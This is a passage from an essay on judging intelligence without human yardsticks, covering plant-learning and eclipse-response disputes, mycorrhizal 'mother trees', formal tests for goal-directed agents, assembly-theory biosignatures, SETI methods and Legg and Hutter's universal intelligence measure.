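But a thing's origin cannot be enough to deny it credit. Evolution also produced the human brain, yet a mathematician who proves a theorem gets the credit, because she did not inherit the proof. The same reasoning could apply to a tree. When an old oak falls and leaves a gap in the canopy, a young tree beside it grows into the gap. None of its ancestors encountered that particular gap, so in one sense the young tree has responded to something new. But it did so by growing towards light, as its ancestors did. The tree would deserve much more of the credit if it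 had discovered during its own life that some local sign predicts where light will appear, and had grown accordingly.

### The case for plant intelligence

Trewavas (2016) argues in *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* that plants are intelligent. He condensed some 70 descriptions of intelligence into a definition that stresses fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing. Intelligent behaviour, he says, requires an organism to assess different choices and take the beneficial one. He thinks the cambium, a thin layer of dividing cells under the bark, does this when it alters the vessels that supply the branches, so that some branches get more resources and others fewer. He also adopts Darwin's comparison of the root tip to the brain of a simple animal, because about 200 cells there respond to many signals as a unit. He takes error correction and an ability to count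 to five as signs of intention.

A much simpler process could produce the same branch growth. If each branch drew supplies in proportion to the light it caught, the well-lit branches would get more without anything in the tree comparing them. To show that a tree assesses its choices, someone would need a case in which this simple rule and assessment lead to different growth.

Biologists largely agree about what plants can do, and Rosciglione gives several examples. When an insect wounds a leaf of thale cress, the chemical glutamate signals the wound by setting off waves of calcium, which travel to distant parts of the plant and start defences there. The same plant changes its defences in response to the vibrations of a chewing insect, but not to other vibrations. Dodder, a parasitic vine, locates its hosts by the chemicals they give off. Rosciglione thinks the dispute is mainly about whether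 to call these abilities cognition or sophisticated physiology, and warns that being sensitive to the right things is not automatically cognition.

This disagreement over description became public in 2006, when Eric Brenner and five colleagues proposed a field called "plant neurobiology" in the journal *Trends in Plant Science*. They wanted to study how plants take in and combine information, and pointed out that plants use electrical signals and contain some of the chemicals that carry messages between animal nerve cells. The following year, Amedeo Alpi and 35 other plant scientists objected in the same journal. They wrote that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain, and that the new name did not improve understanding of how plants send signals.

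Alpi and his colleagues had a good case against the name. But the absence of neurons would rule out plant intelligence only if intelligence required neurons, and then no computer could be intelligent either. Researchers still disagree about whether plants are intelligent. In *Plant Intelligence from a Comparative Psychology Perspective*, Castiello (2023) answers "Yes, of course they are", but says that equally prestigious experts insist that plant behaviour does not meet the necessary conditions.

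### Whether peas can learn

An experiment on learning is more likely to advance the argument, because a plant that learns acquires a behaviour it did not inherit. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) adapted Ivan Pavlov's experiments, in which dogs learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. They used pea seedlings in place of dogs, blue light in place of food and a breeze from a small fan in place of the sound. Seedlings naturally grow towards blue light, and a preliminary trial suggested that the fan neither attracted nor repelled them.

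Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe, so that it would eventually have to enter one of two arms. Training lasted three days, with three sessions a day. In each session, a fan ran for an hour before a light came on. The light appeared in the same arm as the fan for one group of seedlings and in the opposite arm for the other. The position of the light changed between sessions, so the fan was the only guide to where it would appear next.

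On the fourth day, 26 of the seedlings got the fan without the light. The experimenters placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned the association would grow away from the arm where it had last received light. Another 19 seedlings, the controls, got neither fan nor light, and all of them grew towards that arm. Among the seedlings tested with the fan, 62 per cent of the first group grew towards it and 69 per cent of the second group grew away from it, as expected from their training.

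There were 13 tested seedlings in each group, so 17 of the 26 grew in the direction the fan indicated. That is not impressive by itself, since 26 tosses of a fair coin would give 17 or more heads about one time in 12. The contrast with the controls made the result striking. If seedlings always grow towards the last light, something must have turned 17 of them the other way. Learning would explain it, but so would a breeze that disrupted their usual growth and left them to go either way.

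A second experiment further supported the idea of learning. With the fan and light in the same arm, most of the tested seedlings again followed the fan if they were trained during their daytime, which was set by a daily temperature cycle. When they were trained at other times in the cycle, only 47 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another followed it. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that plants learn by association, and that an internal clock affects when they can do it.

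Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the main experiment with more seedlings. An observer with no other part in the work scored them in random order. The fan made no significant difference, either when it had been in the same arm as the light (61 tested seedlings and 60 controls) or in the opposite arm (42 and 40).

Unlike Gagliano's controls, Markel's had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light. This casts doubt on the contrast that made the original result striking. It also made Markel's own test less sensitive, because a small effect of the fan would be hard to detect in seedlings that were growing almost at random. Markel also had to use a different variety of pea, and excluded about 40 per cent of the seedlings because they had grown too quickly or too slowly.

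Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, answered that Markel's procedure was unsuitable for testing this kind of learning. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, compared the two set-ups and argued that the differences could not explain the failure. Earlier research also gives reason for caution. *Debunking a myth*, which argues against plant consciousness, cites a review of earlier experiments, mostly from the 1960s, on learning by association in plants. The experiments had mixed results, and nobody had replicated the positive ones.

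It is therefore unproven whether peas can learn in this way. The two sides disagree about lamps, varieties, sample sizes and controls, and further experiments could settle these disagreements. Markel agreed that a repeatable result would force biologists to reconsider the nature of learning. Neither side thinks that the differences between peas and people prevent human observers from answering the question.

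### Spruces, an eclipse and a thunderstorm

An observer can easily read foresight into a coincidence, as a more spectacular claim shows. *Bioelectrical synchronization of Picea abies during a solar eclipse* (Chiolerio, Gagliano and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in the Dolomites, in northern Italy, that used electrodes to record electrical activity in three living spruces and five stumps before, during and after a partial eclipse on 25 October 2022. According to the analysis, the trees began to respond about 14 hours before the eclipse and their activity became more synchronised, most strongly between the two older trees, which were about 70 years old.

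Chiolerio and colleagues concluded that the trees had anticipated the eclipse. Since neither light nor air temperature could have signalled it so early, they proposed that the trees had detected a change in the combined gravity of the Sun and Moon. Eclipses in the same series recur about every 18 years, so older trees might have experienced the pattern before.

Novoplansky and Yizhaq, in *Eclipse of reason*, offered a simpler explanation, the weather. The temperature had dropped sharply and rain had peaked about 14 hours before the eclipse. There was also a thunderstorm, and 18 of the 20 lightning strikes that landed within 45 kilometres of the trees over four days fell in those 14 hours. The recording sites were only 10 to 30 metres apart, so one storm could have affected all the trees at once without any communication between them.

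Their objections to the gravity proposal are even stronger. The relevant differences in gravity are about a ten-millionth of the Earth's pull, roughly a thousand times too small for even the most sensitive roots to detect. Past eclipses would also have been a poor guide, because each eclipse in a series follows a different path. For example, the 2004 eclipse passed over eastern Asia, not Italy.

The eclipse gave the trees little to prepare for. It reduced sunlight by an average of 10.5 per cent for two hours. McDonald, in *Could a forest's response to a solar eclipse have really been just a thunderstorm?*, quotes Novoplansky as saying there was still about twice as much light as the trees could use.

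The storm explanation is only a hypothesis about a single event, and Novoplansky and Yizhaq suggest testing it against longer recordings from the same forest. But weather is known to affect plants, whereas the eclipse explanation requires an undetectable signal and a memory for it.

They accept that plants often anticipate trouble, so they are not prejudiced against plants. For example, a plant can respond to slight changes in the amount and colour of light that reveal a growing neighbour, long before the neighbour shades it. These changes are a reliable cue, and the plant benefits from responding early. Before the eclipse, the spruces had no reliable cue that they could detect, and an early response would not have benefited them.

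### Fungi and "mother trees"

Similar questions arise about the fungi that link the roots of different trees. Popular accounts describe old "mother trees" that feed and warn their young through these networks. In a 2023 review, Justine Karst and two colleagues examined three common claims: that the networks are widespread in forests, that seedlings grow better because they receive resources through the networks, and that mature trees preferentially send resources and warnings to their offspring. They judged the evidence for the first two claims insufficient and found no published field evidence for the third. They also found that scientists had often overstated the results of earlier field studies when citing them. *Fungi between threat and promise* notes that this caution does not mean denying that the networks exist.

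Some researchers think the review went too far. Klein, Rog and colleagues (2023), in *Belowground carbon transfer across mycorrhizal networks among trees*, say that experiments demonstrated carbon transfer in the laboratory more than half a century earlier, and later in the field. The ecologist Suzanne Simard, whose memoir made the mother tree famous, and two colleagues defended her work in *Response to questions about common mycorrhizal networks* (2024). In her 1997 experiment, western redcedars, which associate with a different type of fungus, received only 18 per cent as much labelled carbon as passed between birches and Douglas firs. Simard and her colleagues infer that most of the carbon that moved between birch and fir went through shared fungi, and some through the soil. Critics suggest that differences in root density might explain the gap, but Simard and her colleagues reply that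 the cedars' roots were just as vigorous.

The dispute over the carbon hardly matters to the question of intelligence, because sugar could move passively from a tree that has plenty to one that has little. It would matter more if a tree distinguished its own seedlings from others and favoured them, but that claim has the least support. Simard and her colleagues say they have discovered that trees recognise their kin, but accept that the underground mechanism remains elusive. Even if they are right, the trees could be following a fixed rule for favouring relatives that evolved by natural selection, as many insects do.

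### Slowness

An observer can miss slow behaviour by not watching for long enough. A person who saws a branch off a tree will see no response an hour later, but may find new shoots around the cut after three summers.

People also seem to use speed as a sign of a mind. In 2007 the psychologists Carey Morewedge, Jesse Preston and Daniel Wegner reported that people credit animals and robots with more of a mind when these move at about human speed. If so, people would credit a tree with less of a mind because it moves so slowly, even if they knew it was responding.

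Time-lapse film corrects some of this error. The tip of a climbing bean sweeps round in a circle as it grows, and one turn can take about two hours. A film sped up 3,600 times shows that turn in two seconds, so viewers can watch the shoot sweep round, touch a pole and wind itself around it. Charles Darwin traced such movements without a camera by marking a plant's position on a sheet of glass at intervals and joining the dots.

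But a film that speeds up a plant also gives it the pace of an animal. Viewers may think the shoot is searching for the pole, hesitating and then lunging at it. People readily interpret movement this way. When the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of moving triangles and a disc in 1944, nearly all described the shapes as living beings with motives. Time-lapse can make even things with no aims look purposeful, so that frost seems to creep across a window and clouds seem to hurry over a hill.

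To separate the shoot's behaviour from the viewer's interpretation, an experimenter could set up many shoots, move the pole to a different side for half of them before they reached it, and record where they went. If the shoots bent towards the new position more often than towards an empty one, they would be detecting the pole somehow, and the experimenter could then look for the cue. If they kept circling as before and met the pole by chance, the lunge would have been an illusion. The result would not depend on the speed of the film.

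Records can overcome slowness in other cases too. Markel pointed out that Gagliano's group had stretched the timing of animal experiments to suit plants, using signals that lasted an hour or more instead of a few seconds. A machine that acted over decades would need an even longer experiment, perhaps with several generations of experimenters. This would be inconvenient, but people could still judge the machine.

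### What each view implies about the tree

On the performance view, a tree does very well at a few tasks and can do almost nothing else. It can collect water, light and minerals in a wide range of conditions, and Flint wrote in 2020 that no machine could gather and use resources so flexibly or recover from such drastic damage. If the test consists of human tasks, such as mathematics and conversation, a tree fails all of them. A fairer test would include problems of growth and survival, but a tree would still do badly at new ones. For instance, wire tied tightly around the trunk can slowly strangle a tree, which will never find a way to remove it. So on this view a tree is competent but not intelligent, unless the required range of tasks is very narrow.

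On the process view, whether a tree is intelligent depends on what happens inside it. Block did not require a brain, so a defender of this view should not dismiss the tree just because it has no neurons. But if everything a tree does follows rules that natural selection has fixed, its apparent cleverness should be credited to natural selection, much as the lookup-table machine's wit was credited to its programmers. Reliable evidence of learning would weaken that argument. On current evidence, the process view implies that a tree is probably not intelligent. A good experiment is more likely to change this conclusion than those of the other views.

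On the expectation view, a tree lacks intelligence because people do not react to it as they do to intelligent things, and there is no further fact that they might be missing. Trewavas can then only be encouraging people to react differently, not correcting a mistake. The view also implies that if enough people watched time-lapse films of trees and came to expect intelligence from them, trees would become intelligent without changing in any way. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to think that people's reactions are fallible evidence of intelligence and do not create it.

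On the effects view, a tree is strong evidence of an optimisation process, but natural selection did most of the optimising. The tree's own optimising does not extend far beyond the situations that shaped its species, so it falls well short of the breadth that Yudkowsky required of intelligence.

Three of the views imply that an ordinary tree has little or no intelligence, if intelligence requires more than the ability to adapt. They also imply what evidence would change that conclusion. The expectation view leads to the same answer, but on that view the answer describes how people react.

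### What follows for the comparison with machines

Researchers have tested plants by disturbing them to see whether they recover, giving them choices, and trying to train them. Some results are clear, such as the regrowth of a felled tree, but others are still disputed, such as learning in peas. Judging a plant's intelligence is difficult, but this research gives no reason to accept the sceptic's claim that nobody could tell how intelligent a tree is.

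The sceptic can reply, largely correctly, that these tests still come from the study of animals. Pavlov's method was designed for dogs, and a Y-shaped maze suits an animal that must go one way or the other. A plant rarely faces that choice, since it can grow in many directions at once. A fairer test might spread a plant's roots across several pots, supply nitrogen to each pot in turn, and see whether the roots began to grow in a pot shortly before the nitrogen arrived there. Even this would be a test of learning, an idea that psychologists developed by studying animals.

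But the reason for testing learning applies beyond animals. Markel describes learning as useful wherever an organism could exploit patterns that its instincts do not already cover. A tree, an octopus or an alien machine could be in that position. The choice of mazes and rewards reflects human habits, but the tests are meant to detect an ability that does not depend on those habits.

An unsuitable test is therefore more likely to miss an ability than to indicate one that isn't there. If peas reliably followed the fan in well-controlled trials, their success would be impressive because the maze was designed with animals in mind. Failure would be much weaker evidence, because peas might learn something else in another way. The same is true of an unfamiliar machine, but engineers have an advantage over botanists because they can often restore a machine to an earlier state and repeat a test thousands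 of times with one detail changed. Botanists cannot expose a spruce to the same thunderstorm again without the eclipse.

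## Detecting a goal-directed system without assuming human goals

In 2014 a contributor to an online forum asked whether an observer could tell from history alone that an intelligent optimiser had been at work, and not a random process. In this scenario, a mind has steered the world towards the future it preferred and then stopped. The observer arrives afterwards with a complete record of what happened. She cannot look inside the mind or run history again, and she may not assume that it wanted anything a human would want.

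The explorer who found the alien machine had an easier task, because its gears and cables solved problems she already knew. When someone in the discussion suggested that watches and hammers would reveal that someone had made them, the questioner replied that this was still a comparison with human artefacts, unless one could prove that nearly all goals lead to such tools.

One example in the discussion was that if a thermostat counts as wanting a certain temperature, a rock might count as a mind that wants to go on existing and has therefore decided to be hard. This goal fits everything the rock does but, like the coin's supposed wish to land heads, adds nothing to a plainer description.

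Another example compared a star with a human body. Both are orderly and long-lasting, and one participant doubted that a general test could tell them apart. Another answered that a large enough cloud of hydrogen will form a star without help, but a heap of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen will almost certainly never form a person. The first participant pointed out that this depends on location, since people are common on Earth and stars do not form here.

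People are common on Earth only because other people produce them, so the baseline has to be what the same materials would do if living things had never affected them. This comparison reveals natural selection, which biologists discovered from its effects without knowing in advance what it favoured. A historical record can therefore reveal an optimising process to people who have not guessed what it optimises, though it is less clear whether it can also reveal a goal.

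### Why actions do not settle goals

Suppose a robot on another planet walks to a lake every morning and stops a metre from the edge. It may want to reach the water and misjudge the distance, or it may want to stand exactly where it stops. When the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations like this, the problem is called underdetermination.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) wrote about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They split an explanation of behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, which turns the goal into actions and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. They proved that for any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that connects them, so behaviour alone cannot determine the goal. Four explanations of the robot show how this works.

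| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach the water | Sensibly, but it misjudges the last metre |
| To make exactly the movements it makes | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that takes no account of goals |
| To avoid making the movements it makes | As badly as possible |

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knew what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. Their main result is that preferring the simplest explanation also fails. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the goal and the planner.

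Any explanation that fits must generate the robot's behaviour, so even the simplest one is at least about as complex as the behaviour itself. The explanations in the last three rows of the table add only a few short instructions to the behaviour, such as "want whatever you do", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation in the first row probably takes a longer program, because it must also specify how the robot misjudges distance. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity also cannot distinguish a robot that wants the water from one that wants to avoid it and always chooses badly.

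Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they called normative assumptions. They argued that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

An observer of an alien cannot rely on the assumptions that people make about each other, but she could use weaker ones. She could assume that a system's goals concern the world outside it and not just its own movements, which rules out the second row. She could also assume that a system does better than chance at getting what it wants, which rules out the fourth. Neither assumption involves a human desire. However, evolution would not justify the second assumption, because a robot that wants the opposite of what a sensible robot wants, and chooses badly, behaves the same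 way and so would survive just as well.

Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for satisfying the robot's preferences, but less for detecting whether it is pursuing a goal. An agent that always finds the worst move must be as good at telling moves apart as one that always finds the best.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score with this property. In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. The score is how much better an observer predicts the mouse's move by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the average logarithm of the probability she gives to its actual move rises from −0.69 to −0.50, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always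 goes to the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it. MacDermott and colleagues accepted this equal scoring because the score measures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident.

### Agents and devices

The remaining case is a robot that has no goal and follows a rule. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a test that compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. One describes the system as a *device*, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The other describes it as an *agent*, which has a goal and takes the actions that would best achieve it. The test uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each explanation according to how well it predicted what the system did.

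Some behaviour is better explained by a goal, and some by a rule for how the system reacts. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain the curve of its path, but Newton's laws do. A neural network that plays Go can be purely reactive, but its rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

Suppose a system moves on a grid, one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Of 100 possible targets, only one lies directly to its right, ten squares away. The system takes ten steps to the right and reaches that target.

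1. If the system moves at random, each step has a probability of 1/4. The probability of all ten is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million.
2. If it is an agent that wants one of the 100 targets and makes the best move 90 per cent of the time, the probability is 1/100 × 0.9^10, or about 0.0035. The other 99 targets add very little.
3. The second figure is about 3,700 times the first. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 3,700 to 1 in favour of the agent.

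This result is not decisive, because the system could also be a device that always tries to move in one direction, in this case right. Suppose there are four possible devices, one for each direction, and each is also 90 per cent reliable. The probability of the ten steps is then 1/4 × 0.9^10, which is 25 times the agent's figure. Once the target and direction are fixed, the agent and the device predict the steps equally well, but the observer had to pick the agent's target from 100 possibilities and the device's direction from only four.

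Suppose the experimenter repeats the run and drops a wall in front of the system when it is two squares from the target. The system takes the shortest way round, which is two squares up, two right and two down. The agent would make each of the four vertical moves with a probability of 0.9, because each was the best move available. The device would make each only by mistake, with a probability of 1/30, because its 10 per cent chance of error is divided among three wrong directions. Each of these moves therefore favours the agent by 27 to 1, and together they favour it by about 530,000 to 1. After allowing for the device's 25 to 1 advantage, the odds are about 21,000 to 1 in favour of the agent.

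Orseau and colleagues used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons as possible goals. Each device reacted to whatever was in front of it and to its own last move, which allows about 10^14 different rules. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured a device over an agent by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the test favoured an agent by about 900 to 1.

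The system did not have to be efficient to be recognised as an agent. In another run it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, and the odds were still nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by any simple rule. The system did not need a constant goal either. In one run it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. This behaviour fitted a device better than an agent with a single goal, but it fitted an agent that could change goals far better than either.

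When the system moved at random for 100 steps, the test gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, although neither type of explanation had predicted the moves better than chance. The test picks the best of the explanations it includes, even if all of them are poor. An observer who had not thought of the right kind of device could therefore mistake a device for an agent.

The observer also has to decide which rules count as devices. A computer program could contain a map, a target and a method for finding routes, and print only the moves. If that program is a device, every computable agent can also be described as a device by adding a fixed amount to the length of the description. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest reducing it by penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. The problem matters less than it seems, because a rule that works by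 finding the way to a target still contains the target. An observer who calls the system a device would still have to mention the target to describe the system briefly.

### Changing the conditions

The wall changed the verdict because it separated two explanations that had made identical predictions. Another thousand steps across an empty grid would not have separated them. Yet one detour is not conclusive. In another run, Orseau and colleagues had the system turn whenever it met a wall. The test strongly favoured a device with the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", although the behaviour could also be described as wanting to avoid walls. A device that kept close to walls might also have got round the obstacle in the earlier example. The experimenter could check by moving the target. An agent that wanted the target would change course, while a wall-following device would go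 on following the wall.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used this idea to define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Their contrasting example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not adapt to a wider one. They objected that the test by Orseau and colleagues is based only on what a system actually does, so it might wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

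Strangely, their definition implies that a thermostat is not an agent, but that a thermostat and its designers together are. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, but designers who had known about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them, as the tree does from natural selection. The definition also excludes most programs that have finished learning, however capable, because they would need retraining to cope with such a change. It is therefore too strict as a test of intelligence, though changing the effects of a system's actions is still a good experiment.

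The observer in the 2014 question has only a record, so she can't experiment. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score cannot be computed from observations alone, because it requires trying out other ways of acting in the same environment. But a long record contains accidents that can partly substitute for experiments. Suppose floods broke an embankment forty times in a thousand years, and the gap always closed within a month, sometimes with clay, sometimes with timber, and once by diverting the river. No single repair would prove much. But if the methods had only their result in common, a fixed rule would need a separate clause for each repair, while "something keeps this valley dry" would cover them all. The answer to the question is therefore yes for a record like that, and probably no for a record of one undisturbed success.

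### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

These tests require the observer to decide what the system is, what it can do and what to measure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can avoid such decisions. Under the definition it adopts, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt in pursuit of it. The paper argues that each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

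The most familiar choice an observer makes is where to draw the system's boundary. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in her model. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its motion, unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that goal, so the observer needs some principle for ruling out such goals. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A rule that gives each input its own fixed output is adaptive if different outputs count as a change, but not if only a change in the rule does.

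Abel and colleagues make a good case that a claim about agency is incomplete until someone has made these choices. The choices set a frame of reference, which need not be a human one. A train's speed also depends on a frame, since the train moves relative to the platform but not relative to its passengers. An alien who measured the speed relative to the platform would still get the same figure as a human who did so. In the same way, two observers from different species who made the same four choices would have to agree about whether a system was an agent.

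The harder question is whether only human interests could favour one frame over another. Abel and colleagues describe the choices as arbitrary, but they leave open how to choose a frame and mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. Predictive power does not depend on human opinion. Any observer, human or alien, can better predict where the mouse will go when someone moves the cheese by treating the mouse as one system than by drawing the boundary around its left ear and half of the floor.

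The comparison with speed is limited because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a comparable rule for agency. Abel and colleagues have not yet given a precise mathematical definition of a frame.

Human habits are more likely to affect what observers think of measuring. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their score depends heavily on this choice. Any system that acts predictably gets the highest score if the observer measures only its own movements and considers enough possible goals. A system that is steering something nobody has thought to measure may get a very low score, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there isn't one. They also proved that if a distant result depends on a system's actions only through some earlier state, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards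 the result. Some evidence of a long-term goal may therefore be available long before the result.

Observers can also describe a goal too broadly or too narrowly. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants cheese, or this piece of cheese, or to stop being hungry, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. The same difficulty appears in one of the experiments by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a simulated agent had to reach any square in a goal region next to a cliff. As the region grew from one square to four, the agent's score for its real goal fell, because the region became easier to reach. But its score stayed high when the program could choose the best-fitting goal, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so appeared to want only those.

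Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such a score describes only how well someone's chosen model fits a system. But how well the model fits is a matter of fact. People choose a coastal map's scale and what to put on it, yet a ship that follows a bad map can still run aground. An observer should therefore not expect to find one correct description of a goal. She can still establish that a mouse is heading for the cheese, even if she can't tell whether it would have gone to another kind of cheese just as readily.

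*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the test of agency, and that behaviour can mislead. Looking inside the system is an alternative, but mechanisms are also hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained another program to identify, from a network's internal numbers, which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This was a small experiment, and a better program might have succeeded. But running each network on examples of both tasks would probably have revealed the answer quickly, which is a point in favour of testing behaviour.

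### Molecules that only living things make

Scientists searching for life on other planets face a similar problem, since they do not know what alien life is made of. *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) proposes looking for any complicated molecule that exists in many identical copies. One such molecule might form by chance, but thousands of identical copies would be very unlikely to.

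The *assembly index* measures an object's complexity as the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it when any part already built can be reused. BANANA can be built from single letters in four steps, by joining N and A, then two copies of NA, then B and A, and finally BA and NANA. AAAAAA is just as long but takes only three steps because it is more repetitive, so more of it can be built from reused parts. For molecules, the building blocks are chemical bonds. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) gives an index of 12 for the amino acid tryptophan and 21 for ATP, which carries energy in cells.

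Marshall and colleagues simulated random assembly and estimated that a molecule with an index between 15 and 20 would form by chance about once in 10^23 molecules, far too rarely for any instrument to detect. They also found a way to estimate the index without knowing a molecule's structure, by counting the different fragments it breaks into in a mass spectrometer. In more than 100 known compounds, this count had a correlation of 0.89 with the index.

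They then tested samples from living and non-living sources, including meteorites, simple chemical mixtures and some whose origin the experimenters did not know. According to the summary in *Assembly Spaces* (2026), only samples from living things contained detectable amounts (more than about 10,000 copies) of molecules with an index above 15. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have since used machine learning to estimate the index from such measurements, and say that careful calibration would make the estimates more reliable.

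The threshold of 15 is disputed. Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, calculated the index for clusters of atoms that are thought to form in water before certain minerals crystallise. The clusters in two rare minerals, ewingite and ilmajokite, had indices of 20 and 21, though nothing living made them. A stricter way of counting steps reduced both figures to 18, but it would probably also lower the threshold to 13 or 14. Hazen and colleagues concluded that a high index is not an unambiguous sign of life. They also report other critics' complaints that the theory ignores how fast real reactions go and how much energy they need.

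Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, replied that their threshold came from measurements of organic molecules, whereas the figures for minerals were theoretical. Hazen's group answered in *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices’* that what the threshold is, and whether the same one applies to both kinds of chemistry, were still open questions. *Metrology of Complexity* also describes about 15 as an empirical value for the water-based organic chemistry that the experiments covered.

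The method makes no assumption about what alien organisms are like, but it depends on knowing what nature does unaided, as does the explorer's judgement of the alien machine. This is a significant restriction because, on a planet with unfamiliar chemistry, scientists would need to study lifeless samples before they could set a threshold.

Assembly theory was designed to detect life, and bacteria would pass its test easily. *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* suggests that complex medicines could be signs of technology, since many of them would not exist without it. But the assembly index cannot distinguish a medicine from a natural product. Marshall and colleagues use Taxol, a cancer drug, as their example of a molecule too complex to form by chance. Yew trees make Taxol and chemists have made it in the laboratory, so an explorer who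 found it on another planet could not tell from the molecule alone whether a tree or a chemist had made it.

### Searches for alien technology

The sceptic's objection arises in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The astronomer Schneider (2011), in *Philosophy and problems of the definition of Extraterrestrial Life*, finds it paradoxical to define alien intelligence in human terms, and calls human intelligence "a kind of prison" that we have to escape. He also notes that nobody regards stars as alive, although they are complex, stable and self-renewing, as astrobiologists expect living things to be. He concludes that any claim to have found living beings will be arbitrary.

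Schneider's worry applies most strongly to interpreting a message, which may be impossible without shared concepts. Detecting a transmitter requires much less. Astronomers usually look for radio signals confined to a very narrow band of frequencies, because known natural sources spread their energy over wider bands. They could suspect a transmitter from such a signal without knowing what it meant.

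Even without assuming human goals, observers could be wrong about what nature can produce. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, found a radio source that pulsed regularly every 1.3 seconds. She and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, half-jokingly labelled it LGM-1, for "little green men". She soon found a second source in another part of the sky, which made it much less likely that either was a message, and astronomers eventually explained the pulses as beams from spinning neutron stars. The initial uncertainty came from not knowing that a star could pulse so regularly, rather than from misunderstanding an alien's goals.

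Radio searches could also miss aliens who don't use radio, or whose messages might be compressed so efficiently that they look like random noise to anyone without the code. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a search that assumes less. Any civilisation that used a large share of its star's energy would have to get rid of the waste heat, whatever it used the energy for, so its star should give off unusually strong infrared light. Astronomers can look for this without guessing what the aliens want or how they communicate. But dust around the star can produce a similar glow, as can a distant galaxy behind it, so astronomers have to rule out both before they can suspect a civilisation.

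## Measuring intelligence without a human yardstick

An astronomer who discovered a civilisation by its waste heat would know that it used a great deal of energy, but not how intelligent it was. To find out, she would need a measure of intelligence, and the familiar ones are based on humans. An IQ score, for example, compares a person with other people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a score that would apply to any agent and make no reference to people. It defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and turned that definition into a formula.

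### The universal intelligence measure

In the formula, an *environment* is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observations and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good player will notice if the coins are biased and change her guess. Much as in animal training, nobody has to explain the goal to the agent in words, because its goal is always to collect as much reward as it can.

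The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The symbol μ stands for an environment, and Σ sums a term for every environment a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V is always between 0 and 1.

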